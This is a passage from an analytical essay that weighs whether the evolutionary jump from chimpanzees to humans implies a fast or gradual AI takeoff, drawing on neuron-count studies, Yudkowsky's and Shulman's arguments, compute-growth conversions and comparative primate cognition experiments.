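 claim that each gain in intelligence is ten times harder than the last, which someone who expects runaway growth to fizzle out might make. By his dates, it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a small brain, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*. If improvement had become ten times harder, the second step should have taken far longer.

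He accepted that anyone could pick three fossils to suit an argument, and that this comparison works only if the two steps brought similar gains in intelligence. His evidence that they did was fairly loose. He thought brain size, preserved tools, campfires and the anatomy of speech all showed steady or somewhat accelerating progress.

His argument from energy is more precise. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19 percent. If extra thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink, because the body could use that energy for something else, such as fighting disease. But our ancestors' brains grew, so better algorithms must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting.

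Yudkowsky treats these returns as a lower bound because he thinks intelligent engineers can do better than natural selection. He gives two formulas for a mutation that increases its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*:

chance of spreading to everyone = 2*s*

generations needed = 2 ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

A mutation with a 3 percent advantage, in a population of 500,000, has a 6 percent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations, or more than 200,000 years at 25 years to a generation. Improvements to the brain must therefore have kept bringing noticeable benefits, or they would hardly have spread. Every stage of an evolved design also has to work well enough to survive, whereas an engineer can plan several steps ahead.

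So if natural selection could get large gains from modest changes, engineers should get gains at least as large for the same effort. They might still need decades to reach the level of our ancestors seven million years ago, but Yudkowsky claims the rest should then be comparatively easy. He described human intelligence as icing on the cake of chimpanzee intelligence, and said he would be astonished if engineers took eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*.

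The first of two problems with using this lower bound to predict a hard takeoff is that our ancestors may have faced much stronger selection for intelligence than other apes did. As their lives came to depend more on their brains, they would have competed more on thinking ability. Yudkowsky agreed that this probably happened, and that it weakens the case for returns that increase as minds improve. The large gain in ability would then have come from a large amount of selection in a short time, which is consistent with steady returns and makes the cause of the human leap look larger.

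The second problem is that even high returns to effort don't imply a jump in ability. An AI could gain the same amount of ability from each unit of effort and pass through every intermediate stage. The lower bound counts against the idea that progress will stall around the human level, but someone who expects soft takeoff doesn't need to believe that.

### More brain or a better design

The simplest version of the chimpanzee argument is that humans have the same kind of brain as chimpanzees, but more of it. Astral Codex Ten compares two steps in primate evolution, from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human. Each step roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, a count the next section examines, but only the second led to mathematics and spaceships. AI developers might likewise make their models a hundred times larger every few years and get modest results from every increase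 except one.

This version helps forecasters because they can see a model's size. But developers have already quadrupled model size many times, and the hundredfold increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 alone contains more than three quadruplings. Most quadruplings clearly don't produce a leap, so something must be special about the one that does.

Yudkowsky himself doubted in 2013 that brain size explained most of the rise in human intelligence. He argued that natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if an *Australopithecus* with a brain four times larger had been a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. A 25 percent larger brain also can't be enough for superintelligence, because people's brains already vary by that much. But he left open the possibility that a promising AI design could take off simply because someone ran it on vastly more computing power, since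 better algorithms and more hardware each make the other more valuable.

Yudkowsky relies more on the version in which a small change in design opened up many domains at once. Natural selection made human brains good at chipping flint, carrying water and outwitting other people. The same brains can also do the nuclear physics, metallurgy and other work needed to build a power station, though they didn't evolve for any of it. Because evolution adds only a limited number of genes in a few million years, he concludes that some fairly small addition to a chimpanzee-like brain must be able to produce this generality, and that AI researchers could find something similar. The essay *Foom & Doom 1* makes a related prediction about a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet, and offers the human brain as proof that one can exist.

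If this is right, measuring the size of AI models would give little warning, because the crucial change would be an idea. But the argument shows only that something was added, not what it was. Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty in *Hard Takeoff* (December 2008), where he wrote that anyone who attributes a huge leap in intelligence to a final set of changes has to face the question of what those changes were.

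The addition might also be possible only once. Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that humans went from having no symbolic language or accumulating technology to having both, and that an AI that improved on them would only be extending what already exists. But Yudkowsky argued in 2013 that although humans have probably crossed some such thresholds, it would be strange if such a young species had already crossed all of them. For example, people still can't rewrite their own brains or copy themselves onto new hardware.

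He also accepts that AI may take a different route. In 2021 he said that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks through many small adjustments, picks up shallow patterns across a wide range of subjects. This could produce something closer to the gradual path that Christiano expects, at least for a while. Yudkowsky objects to treating that path as the default. A soft takeoff would require AI with shallow abilities to spread through the economy and double world output before anyone found AI with deeper abilities.

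### The village idiot and Einstein

In everyday life, intelligence seems to range from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky prefers a scale that starts with a rock and continues through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimpanzees to humans. On that scale, all humans are close together near the top. An AI that improved steadily would look stupid for decades, then quickly pass everyone from the least able person to the most brilliant.

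*Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction from 2016, works through two invented scales on which AI gains two points a year.

| | Everyday scale | Evolutionary scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 30 |
| Chimpanzee | 30 | 60 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 90 |
| Average human | 100 | 98 |
| Einstein | 200 | 100 |
| Years from village idiot to Einstein | 70 | 5 |

AI gains ability at the same rate in both columns, but people have seventy years to work alongside roughly human-level machines in one and only five in the other. In this version of the argument, takeoff is short because the human range is narrow, so no jump of any kind is needed.

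The essay justifies the second scale by arguing that evolution took about fifty million years and several major redesigns to get from rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million years and minor changes to get from chimpanzees to humans. The difference between an average person and Einstein required no further evolution. But the scale's numbers aren't fully consistent with this reasoning. The gap between chimpanzees and the village idiot is as large as the gap between rats and chimpanzees, although by the essay's own dates the earlier step took ten times longer. If the points were proportional to time, the step from chimpanzee to human would be 3 points instead of 30, and AI would complete it in 18 months instead of 15 years.

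But evolutionary time may be a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine to match human work. Vinding tests the scale against chess, where the Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A beginner is rated about 300, the highest human rating ever is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, and perfect play is estimated at around 3,600. Carlsen's peak is therefore more than 2,500 points above a beginner but only about 700 below perfect play, the opposite of what the evolutionary scale would lead one to expect.

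The size of these gaps is easier to see from the formula for a player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points higher:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Carlsen would score about 1.6 percent against a perfect player. A beginner would score about one point in three million games against Carlsen, though nobody can check a prediction that extreme. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice in the 1950s to beating the world champion in 1997, and the hardware became about a million times more powerful over that period.

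Vinding notes that chess is a limited game and can't represent every ability. Its ratings also have a ceiling, since nobody can do better than perfect play, while science and engineering have no obvious ceiling. Much of the gap between beginners and champions comes from practice, so it doesn't show that their brains differ greatly. But an AI has to match what skilled people can actually do before it can replace them, and in chess that took a long time.

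Go gives a more mixed picture, because the range of skill from child to champion was wide but programs crossed the last part of it very quickly. In 1997 the best program needed an 11-stone head start to beat an 11-year-old. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, no program had beaten a professional in an even game by September 2015, and six months later one defeated Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion.

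I would put more weight on these games than on either invented scale, because at least someone measured the players.

### Converting evolution into years of AI research

Astral Codex Ten uses a simple calculation to show how the human leap might look at the speed of AI research. Suppose that the evolution of intelligence began with the Cambrian period, about 500 million years ago, and that AI research began in 1955, when a group of scientists proposed the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name. The human line separated from the chimpanzee line about 7 million years ago, so by 2026 the equivalent period in AI is

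7 million ÷ 500 million × 71 years ≈ 1 year

An AI at the chimpanzee level probably couldn't double world output, and it would reach the human level a year later. There would be no time for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. The essay calls the comparison very unlikely and forced, and the result depends heavily on the starting point.

One could instead start with the first primates, which separated from their rodent-like relatives more than 60 million years ago, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens. One could also start only when *Homo sapiens* appeared, about 300,000 years ago, on the grounds that earlier species did little to transform the planet.

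| Evolution starts with | Period counted as the leap | Share of the total | Equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambrian animals | Since the split from chimpanzees | 1.4% | 1 year |
| First primates | Since the split from chimpanzees | 11.7% | 8 years |
| First primates | *Homo sapiens* only | 0.5% | 4 months |
| Cambrian animals | *Homo sapiens* only | 0.06% | 16 days |

The longest of these periods is almost two hundred times the shortest. Eight years would be enough for a soft takeoff by the doubling test, while sixteen days would be a hard takeoff by almost anyone's definition. We can't determine from the fossil record which row to use.

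The calculation also treats every year as equal, although neither evolution nor AI research has proceeded at a constant pace. If AI research effort doubles every year, most of the work is recent, and the next 1.4 percent of the total takes about a week. Stronger selection for intelligence would lengthen the estimate. Yudkowsky considered a hypothetical in which selection on brains was a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus* appeared. The 1.8 million years since then would count as 1.8 billion, and the step from chimpanzee to human would correspond to about 56 years of AI research.

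## Whether the human brain is a scaled-up chimpanzee brain

Calling the human brain a larger chimpanzee brain is a claim about what the two are made of, but until 2009 nobody had directly counted the cells in a whole human brain. Textbooks gave 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, which support the neurons. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2009) describes an informal survey of senior colleagues two years earlier. Most believed that somebody had already established the numbers, but none could name the original source.

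### Counting neurons

Herculano-Houzel counts the cells in a brain with a method called the isotropic fractionator. She dissolves preserved tissue in detergent until the cell nuclei float free in a known volume of liquid, dyes their DNA, and counts the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so the total number of nuclei equals the number of cells. A second stain identifies the neurons. In Muehlhauser's interview *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size* (2014), she said that the method takes a few hours for a small brain and about a month for a human-sized one.

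Dissolving brain tissue into a soup destroys any record of where each cell was. The older method, stereology, keeps that record because researchers cut the brain into thin slices and count cells at sampled spots. However, counting a single mouse brain this way can take more than a week. *Three counting methods agree on cell and neuron number* compares the approaches on the chimpanzee's primary visual cortex. Dissolving the tissue gave a count of 658 million neurons and slicing it gave 695 million, a difference of about 5 percent.

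When her laboratory compared species, it found that brains grow differently in rodents and primates:

rodents: brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.55

primates: brain mass ∝ (number of neurons)^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons weighs 35 times as much, because the neurons also get bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many neurons weighs only 11 times as much, because its neurons stay about the same size on average. The capybara, a giant rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a 75-gram brain, while the capuchin monkey has 3.7 billion in a 52-gram brain.

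Herculano-Houzel derived the primate rule without human data, which makes the human brain a fair test of it. The rule predicts 93 billion neurons for a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms, and human brains actually average 86 billion. A rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion.

The rule fits less well for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer on which perception, planning and language largely depend. It predicts 25 billion neurons there, and humans have about 16 billion. Herculano-Houzel calls this slightly below expectation, though the shortfall is more than a third. If humans had evolved an exceptional number of cortical neurons, the count would be above the prediction. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a later paper, adds that the ratio of cortical neurons to those in the rest of the brain (excluding the cerebellum, at the back of the head) is about as expected for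 a primate, and is not the highest among primates.

She summed up her position in the title of another paper, *The remarkable, yet not extraordinary, human brain as a scaled-up primate brain* (2012). She argues there that human abilities may be remarkable simply because the brain has so many neurons.

### The step from macaque to chimpanzee

If more neurons explain the human leap, earlier increases of the same proportion should also be informative. The increase from rhesus macaque to chimpanzee is a useful comparison because it is proportionally roughly as large as the increase from chimpanzee to human.

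| | Rhesus macaque | Chimpanzee | Human | Macaque to chimpanzee | Chimpanzee to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 75 g | 400 g | 1,500 g | × 5.3 | × 3.8 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 5.5 billion | 28 billion | 86 billion | × 5.1 | × 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 1.7 billion | 7.4 billion | 16.3 billion | × 4.3 | × 2.2 |

Only some of these figures are counts. The chimpanzee's 28 billion is a prediction by Herculano-Houzel that appears in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), a collection that includes her 2012 paper. The macaque's 5.5 billion comes from applying the primate rule to a 75-gram brain. *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere* reports 3.7 billion neurons in half of one animal's cortex, based on samples from 742 places. The table doubles that figure to estimate the chimpanzee's whole cortex.

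The number of neurons in the human cortex is also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and within each study some people had at least twice as many as others. The human cortex could therefore have anywhere from 1.4 to 2.8 times as many neurons as the chimpanzee cortex.

Astral Codex Ten's claim that each step roughly quadrupled the number of neurons is close enough for its purpose, but the first step was larger in every row of the table. Herculano-Houzel similarly notes that gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans about three times as many as gorillas. A forecaster who relies on brain size still has to explain why only the last increase produced a leap.

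Herculano-Houzel offers a possible explanation. Neurons work in combination, so ability might rise exponentially with their number, and a brain might gain a new way of processing information above some threshold. A threefold increase in neurons could then matter much more in an ape than in a small monkey.

If ability grows exponentially with neuron count, the size of each step depends on how many neurons the brain gains, whereas the table compares ratios. The gain is about 22 billion neurons from macaque to chimpanzee and 58 billion from chimpanzee to human, so the second step would be much larger even without a threshold. This would fit soft takeoff quite well, since an AI on the same curve would show growing gains at each stage, while a threshold would fit hard takeoff better. Nobody has measured ability across species well enough to choose between an exponential and a threshold, and Herculano-Houzel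 says such differences are hard to quantify.

Comparing humans with living apes also leaves out the extinct species in between. From the size of fossil skulls, she and a colleague estimated 27 to 35 billion neurons for *Australopithecus* and its relative *Paranthropus*, 50 to 60 billion for several early species of *Homo*, 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis*. At the midpoints of these ranges, no group had twice as many neurons as the one before. The number of neurons rose through intermediate stages in the human line, and the gap between humans and living apes looks like a jump partly because the species in those stages are extinct.

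### Elephants and whales

An African elephant's brain weighs 4 to 5 kilograms, about three times as much as a human's, so brain mass alone does not explain why humans developed advanced technology and other animals did not.

Researchers long compared species by brain size relative to body size. The human brain is about seven times as heavy as expected for a mammal of human size, and three times as heavy as expected for a primate of that size. But *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out that this measure ranks capuchin monkeys above gorillas, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests.

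Herculano-Houzel expected neuron counts to solve the puzzle. She thought it more likely that elephant brains followed the rodent rule, which would give them about 23 billion neurons. In 2012 she predicted that humans had more neurons than any other animal.

*The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reported 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human total. About 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45. Herculano-Houzel's best guess is that the elephant needs the extra neurons to control its trunk, which weighs 200 pounds and can make very fine movements. The elephant's cortex is twice as large as a human's but has about a third as many neurons.

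She concluded that the number of neurons in the cortex limits cognitive ability, as long as the cerebellum has enough to support it. This is plausible, and other neuroscientists already considered the cortex a leading candidate. But she had predicted that the elephant's brain would have a low total number of neurons and found a high one, so the elephant supports only her revised account. In Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain*, she suggests that elephants may lack the neurons at the front of the cortex needed for certain tests of self-control.

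Whales are harder to reconcile with the revised version. Published estimates for the orca's cortex are 21 and 43 billion neurons, compared with the usual 16 to 21 billion for a human. The counts are uncertain, because the two main methods give 3.1 and 12.8 billion for the common minke whale, a much wider gap than for the chimpanzee's visual cortex. But if the orca estimates are even roughly right, humans don't have the most cortical neurons of any animal.

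One could reply that a whale uses more of its brain to run its enormous body. Another reply is that whales have no hands, so an orca could be very clever and still leave no technology behind. But this second reply implies that a species' achievements are a poor measure of what its brain can do, and the chimpanzee argument depends on their being a fairly good one.

### What changed besides size

Part of the human brain's extra size seems to come from a change in timing. Primate brains grow fast before birth, and in humans the fast growth continues into early infancy. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, a paper on why higher intelligence is rare, attributes this to changes in how strongly the body uses a few regulatory genes. This is a very small change in design, which supports the premise that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same plan. The paper adds that some parts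 of the brain, especially the cortex, grew more than others.

Humans also have extra copies of some stretches of DNA. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* discusses one that codes for part of a protein and has multiplied in monkeys, apes and especially humans. The paper argues for the hypothesis that more copies led to more neurons, larger brains and greater ability. If it is correct, this genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees affected the brain mainly by adding neurons. Finding a human-specific gene or duplication therefore doesn't by itself show that the human brain works on a new principle.

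Wiring changes with size too. Some neurons in the cortex send fibres to distant areas through the white matter, the brain's long-distance cabling, and the rest connect only to their neighbours. In primates the number with long-distance connections grows more slowly than the total:

neurons with long-distance connections ∝ (neurons in the cortex)^0.841

By the scaling rule for primates, a cortex with 2.2 times as many neurons, like a human's compared with a chimpanzee's, has only 1.9 times as many long-distance connections. The share of neurons with such connections is about an eighth smaller. Larger brains therefore do more of their processing locally, and a human brain isn't an exact enlargement of a chimpanzee's. But a forecaster could predict this difference from size alone, because humans follow the same rule as other primates.

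The sharpest disagreement is over the proportions of brain regions, especially the prefrontal cortex, which matters for planning and self-control. Many scientists thought this region had expanded more than the rest in humans. Gabi, Neves and colleagues (2016), in *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons*, found that it holds about 8 percent of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates. By the figures in the table, the same share amounts to 0.6 billion neurons in a chimpanzee and 1.3 billion in a human. The human prefrontal region alone has about three quarters as many neurons as a macaque's entire cortex.

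Earlier brain-scan studies reached a similar conclusion, but critics object that the researchers measured stand-ins, such as the whole frontal lobe, because scans can't show where the prefrontal cortex begins. Others maintain that the association areas, which combine information from several senses, expanded disproportionately. Both sides agree that humans have far more of this tissue in absolute terms.

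Another challenge comes from a 2013 study by the anthropologists Jeroen Smaers and Christophe Soligo of how the parts of primate brains vary. The pattern most closely tied to overall brain size explained only about a quarter of the variation. They also found that great apes and humans differ from other primates in the prefrontal white matter and in areas that control complex movement. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser that she saw no conflict with her own results, because regions can grow at different rates and still contain the number of neurons that the primate rule predicts for their size. She also thought the differences in proportion were very small.

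Her reply is fair, but it shows how limited the scaling result is. A neuron count doesn't show which neurons connect to each other, and two computers with the same number of transistors can do very different things. Smaers and Soligo's result is also limited. Chimpanzees share the features that set great apes apart from monkeys, so those features can't explain why humans went further than chimpanzees.

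Human and chimpanzee brains also share some finer details. *Dendritic morphology of pyramidal neurons in the chimpanzee neocortex* reports that, of four brain areas studied in chimpanzees, the prefrontal neurons have the most elaborate branches, as they do in humans and macaques.

Kaas (2012), in *The Evolution of Brains from Early Mammals to Humans*, attributes the uniqueness of the human brain to both its size and its division into many specialised areas. The two are difficult to separate, since larger brains may need more areas. *Human brain evolution writ large and small* (2012) says that researchers struggle to tell which human features are by-products of a larger brain and which evolved for a particular ability, such as language.

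The first premise of the chimpanzee argument therefore holds in a weaker form. The human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain enlarged to its size, and most of the known differences in structure either follow from size or look modest. But nobody can yet infer a brain's algorithms from its anatomy, so the evidence neither shows nor rules out a small, crucial change in wiring, which is the version Yudkowsky relies on more.

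### Bigger models and longer training

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, uses Herculano-Houzel's work to compare brains with AI models. A larger brain is like a model with more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a longer childhood is like a longer training run. Humans evolved both a brain about three times as large as a chimpanzee's and a longer childhood, so more computation goes into training each human. Shulman thinks this "brute force" account can explain much of what sets humans apart, and he takes the steady gains from larger AI models as support for it.

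Shulman also thinks animals get far too little training for the size of their brains. DeepMind's Chinchilla study worked out how much data a language model of a given size should be trained on. By that standard, Shulman says, a human-sized brain should get many millions of years of education. No animal could live that long, but a developer can give a model more training by adding more chips.

The comparison makes it possible to convert the human leap into AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, estimates that the computation used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If the step from chimpanzee to human is worth *m* times as much computation, AI developers would cover it in

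months = 12 × ln(*m*) ÷ ln(5)

For three times the neurons, this gives 12 × 1.10 ÷ 1.61, or about eight months. Other ways of measuring the step give somewhat different results.

| What the human brain has more of | Multiple of computation | Time at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the cortex | 2.2 | 6 months |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 3 | 8 months |
| Synapses, if they grow with brain mass | 3.8 | 10 months |
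| Neurons, with a childhood twice as long | 6 | 13 months |
| Neurons, with training data in proportion | 9 | 16 months |

The doubled childhood is only an illustration. The last row follows the Chinchilla result that data should grow in proportion to model size, so a model three times as large needs three times as much data and nine times as much computation.

Every answer is well under two years, so a leap from size alone would leave little time for the four-year doubling in Christiano's test. But at the same rate, developers would also cover the step from macaque to chimpanzee in about a year, and that step changed very little in the world. Four years of fivefold annual growth multiplies computation by 625, which is nearly six triplings. The conversion shows how quickly a leap could pass if one of those triplings produced it, but not which one would, or whether any would.

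It also assumes that neurons and parameters are the same kind of thing. A parameter is a single number, while a neuron is a cell with many connections, each of which can strengthen or weaken. Those connections, called synapses, are a closer match to parameters, although even a synapse does more than store one number. The few available studies suggest that synapse density is about the same across species, so the number of synapses would grow with brain mass. The ten-month figure is based on this relationship.

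A newborn's brain has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a language model's parameters start out random and training has to supply nearly everything. Some of the difference between chimpanzees and humans could lie in that inherited structure, which the conversion leaves out. A child also learns to talk from far less language than a model is trained on, so a year of childhood has no obvious equivalent in training data.

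Growth in computation also leaves out improvements in software. Davidson's median scenario combines the two into effective compute, which grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, it triples in a little under six months.

Comparisons among people also test the size account. In large brain-scan studies, the correlation between brain size and cognitive ability is about 0.25 to 0.3, so size accounts for 6 to 9 percent of the variation in ability. Shulman estimates from this that doubling a person's brain would raise ability by about two standard deviations, or 30 points on an IQ scale. That would be a large gain for one person, but much smaller than the gap between making twig tools and building spacecraft. The estimate also extrapolates far beyond the size of any human brain.

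Herculano-Houzel warns against applying conclusions about species to individuals, or the reverse. Her laboratory's preliminary data on rats of the same age showed no link between brain size and number of neurons, so a larger human brain may not have more neurons than a smaller one. The modest correlation between brain size and intelligence among people is therefore weak evidence against the idea that extra neurons caused the human leap. She expects differences between individuals to depend more on the connections between neurons, which genes, experience and learning help shape.

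## How much of the leap came from culture

The long delay between the extra neurons and spacecraft suggests that the neurons alone were not enough to produce them. By Herculano-Houzel's estimates, *Homo heidelbergensis* already had about as many neurons as people have now, yet nobody farmed until about 12,000 years ago.

The table compares the growth of the brain with some landmarks in technology. The dates for stone tools, spears and harpoons come from the summary of the archaeology in Lewis and Laland (2012), *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*.

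| Event | Years ago | Estimated neurons | Share of the time since the split already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and chimpanzee lines separate | 7 million | Unknown | 0% |
| First known flake tools | 3.39 million | 27–35 billion | 52% |
| Hand axes, *Homo erectus* | 1.8 million | 62 billion | 74% |
| *Homo sapiens*, wooden spears, hearths | 300,000 | About as many as today | 95.7% |
| Bone harpoon points, abstract art | 90,000 | As today | 98.7% |
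| Farming | 12,000 | As today | 99.83% |
| Writing | 5,000 | As today | 99.93% |
| Moon landing | 57 | As today | 99.999% |

The brain grew for millions of years with very little change in technology, which advanced enormously only after brain size had leveled off. Vinding concludes that understanding and technology advanced much more between early humans and today's humans than between chimpanzees and early humans.

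Energy use gives a rough idea of the scale. Humanity now uses about 600 quintillion joules a year, or some 2,400 watts for each of eight billion people. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food. If four million people lived just before farming, and each used 300 watts of food and firewood, the world's total has since grown about 16,000-fold. The earlier rise, when people added fire to food, was only threefold per person.

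The history of farming suggests that human brains 12,000 years ago were probably at least as capable as ours. People in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas began farming independently, and the ancestors of New Guineans had arrived there about 50,000 years ago. Unless each population separately evolved the intelligence needed for farming, their common ancestors already had it.

Brains can also change in shape, however. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018), in *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, found that the braincase of *Homo sapiens* gradually became rounder and reached its present form between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Some of the change in brains was therefore more recent than the table suggests, though it still came long before farming.

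Humans made part of the leap before farming. As foragers, they settled Australia and the Americas, sewed clothes for Arctic winters and hunted mammoths, while chimpanzees never left tropical Africa. The second premise of the chimpanzee argument, that the achievements were enormous and came fast, is right on an evolutionary timescale. But most of them came so long after the brain reached its modern size that something other than brain size must have delayed them.

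### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

Culture is the leading candidate for explaining the leap. According to the *cultural intelligence hypothesis*, humans evolved special skills for learning from other people, which appear early in childhood and let them acquire most of their other distinctive abilities from the knowledge around them. The rival *general intelligence hypothesis* is that a larger brain makes people better at every kind of thinking.

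The two hypotheses make different predictions about children too young for school. If humans simply have more general intelligence, small children should be better than apes at all kinds of problems. If the human advantage comes mostly from culture, there should be an age at which children are no better than apes at problems involving objects but already much better at social ones.

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo, and the orangutans at a care centre in Indonesia. Each did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days.

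Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a reward hidden under one of several moving cups, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach food. The other six were social, such as copying a solution someone had just demonstrated, using a person's pointing or gaze to find food, or working out what someone was trying to do.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
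|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causes | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' goals and gaze | 65 | 40 | 36 |

These results are close to what the cultural intelligence hypothesis predicts. The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, but the children scored twice as high on the social ones. The largest gap by far was in learning from a demonstration, the skill culture most depends on.

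The results varied from task to task, though. In the stick task, which had a single trial, 74 percent of the chimpanzees succeeded, compared with only 23 percent of the children. The children did better than the chimpanzees on the other three tasks about causes. Without the stick task, the children lead on physical tasks by 73 percent to 67. Without the demonstration task, which had three trials, the gap in social scores falls from 38 points to 20. Herrmann and colleagues noticed the pattern in the tasks about causes and suggested that the special human ability might be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

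A larger problem is that the chimpanzees averaged ten years old, so many were close to adulthood, while the children, at two and a half, had most of their mental development ahead of them. Their tie does not show that the two species have similar general intelligence, since a child with a much better general ability to learn might need several more years to show it.

Later work with other animals casts doubt on how much the tests can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 baboons. The monkeys did about as well as the apes overall. Chimpanzees did better than the macaques on tasks about space and causes, but the difference on causes came mainly from the stick task, which no monkey solved. The macaques did better than both ape species at understanding goals and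 gaze.

Birds have also done surprisingly well. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* states the comparison in its title. It also cites a study in which bonobos, the other closest relatives of humans, had social results like those of the chimpanzees. A review, *Recent developments in parrot cognition*, describes a version of the tests given to 37 parrots. The parrots matched chimpanzees on the social tasks and did worse on the physical ones, although they often scored no better than chance.

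Chimpanzees have several times as many neurons as macaques, so their similar scores could mean that neuron count matters little, or that the tests are too easy in some places and too hard in others to separate most animals. Schmitt and colleagues raised both possibilities and noted that the designers had chosen the social tasks to detect specifically human skills. The tests seem the more likely explanation, because parrots responding at chance got the same social scores as chimpanzees.

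The most hostile criticism is about upbringing. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, compare studies of apes and children to early intelligence tests that treated recent immigrants as stupid because they did not know American customs. Unlike the children, the apes took their tests in cages, and most had not grown up with people who pointed at things. In an earlier study of pointing, the children beat the apes on average, but the only two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children.

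Herrmann and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. The apes were bolder than the children around new people and objects, so shyness cannot explain the apes' low social scores. But an ape can be confident around people without having had years of practice in following their gestures.

The experiment is good evidence that human toddlers learn from demonstrations much more readily than sanctuary chimpanzees do, but much weaker evidence that the two species are otherwise equally intelligent.

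Social learning and individual problem-solving may not evolve separately. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested the hypothesis that evolution for social learning also improves the ability to solve problems alone. They compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra and Borneo, two species that differ in the wild, where the Sumatran one is more sociable. The Sumatran orangutans solved problems better, even though both groups lived in similar conditions. If something similar happened in human ancestors, culture helped make individual brains more capable.

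### A chimpanzee's memory

The best-known evidence that individual humans are not better than chimpanzees at everything comes from a chimpanzee named Ayumu. Numerals flash on a screen for about a fifth of a second before white squares cover them, and Ayumu touches the squares in numerical order. Inoue and Matsuzawa reported in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007) that young chimpanzees had a better working memory for numerals than human adults using the same equipment. Working memory holds information in mind for a few seconds while someone uses it. Vinding cites chimpanzees' superior working memory as one way in which humans are not simply smarter.

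But Ayumu had practised for many sessions before he was compared with people who had no practice. Cook and Wilson (2010), in *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?*, trained two university students on the task, and both did substantially better than Ayumu. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins retracts an earlier post that repeated the original claim, and quotes Cook and Wilson's complaint that the claim kept spreading despite this basic error.

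Tetsuro Matsuzawa was unimpressed by the human results. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) describes him holding up a journal that reported them and saying, "Really, I cannot believe this." He had a point that people who need training to match a chimpanzee are not obviously superior. A later paper, *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees*, found that chimpanzees also made more mistakes with longer sequences when the numerals stayed visible, so not every error in the task is a failure of memory.

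Two trained students are a small sample, but they are enough to refute the claim that no human can match Ayumu. A chimpanzee can still come close to people on one narrow task. This makes it less likely that humans have a large advantage in every mental ability, but it is little evidence about the abilities that matter for science.

### Why copying can have a threshold

Chimpanzees have culture too. Researchers have identified 39 behaviours, including ways of using tools and grooming, that are customary in some groups and absent in others for no obvious environmental reason. But chimpanzees seem to lack *cumulative culture*, in which each generation inherits knowledge and techniques, improves them and passes them on. Some groups crack nuts with a hammer and an anvil, but a single clever chimpanzee might have invented the whole method.

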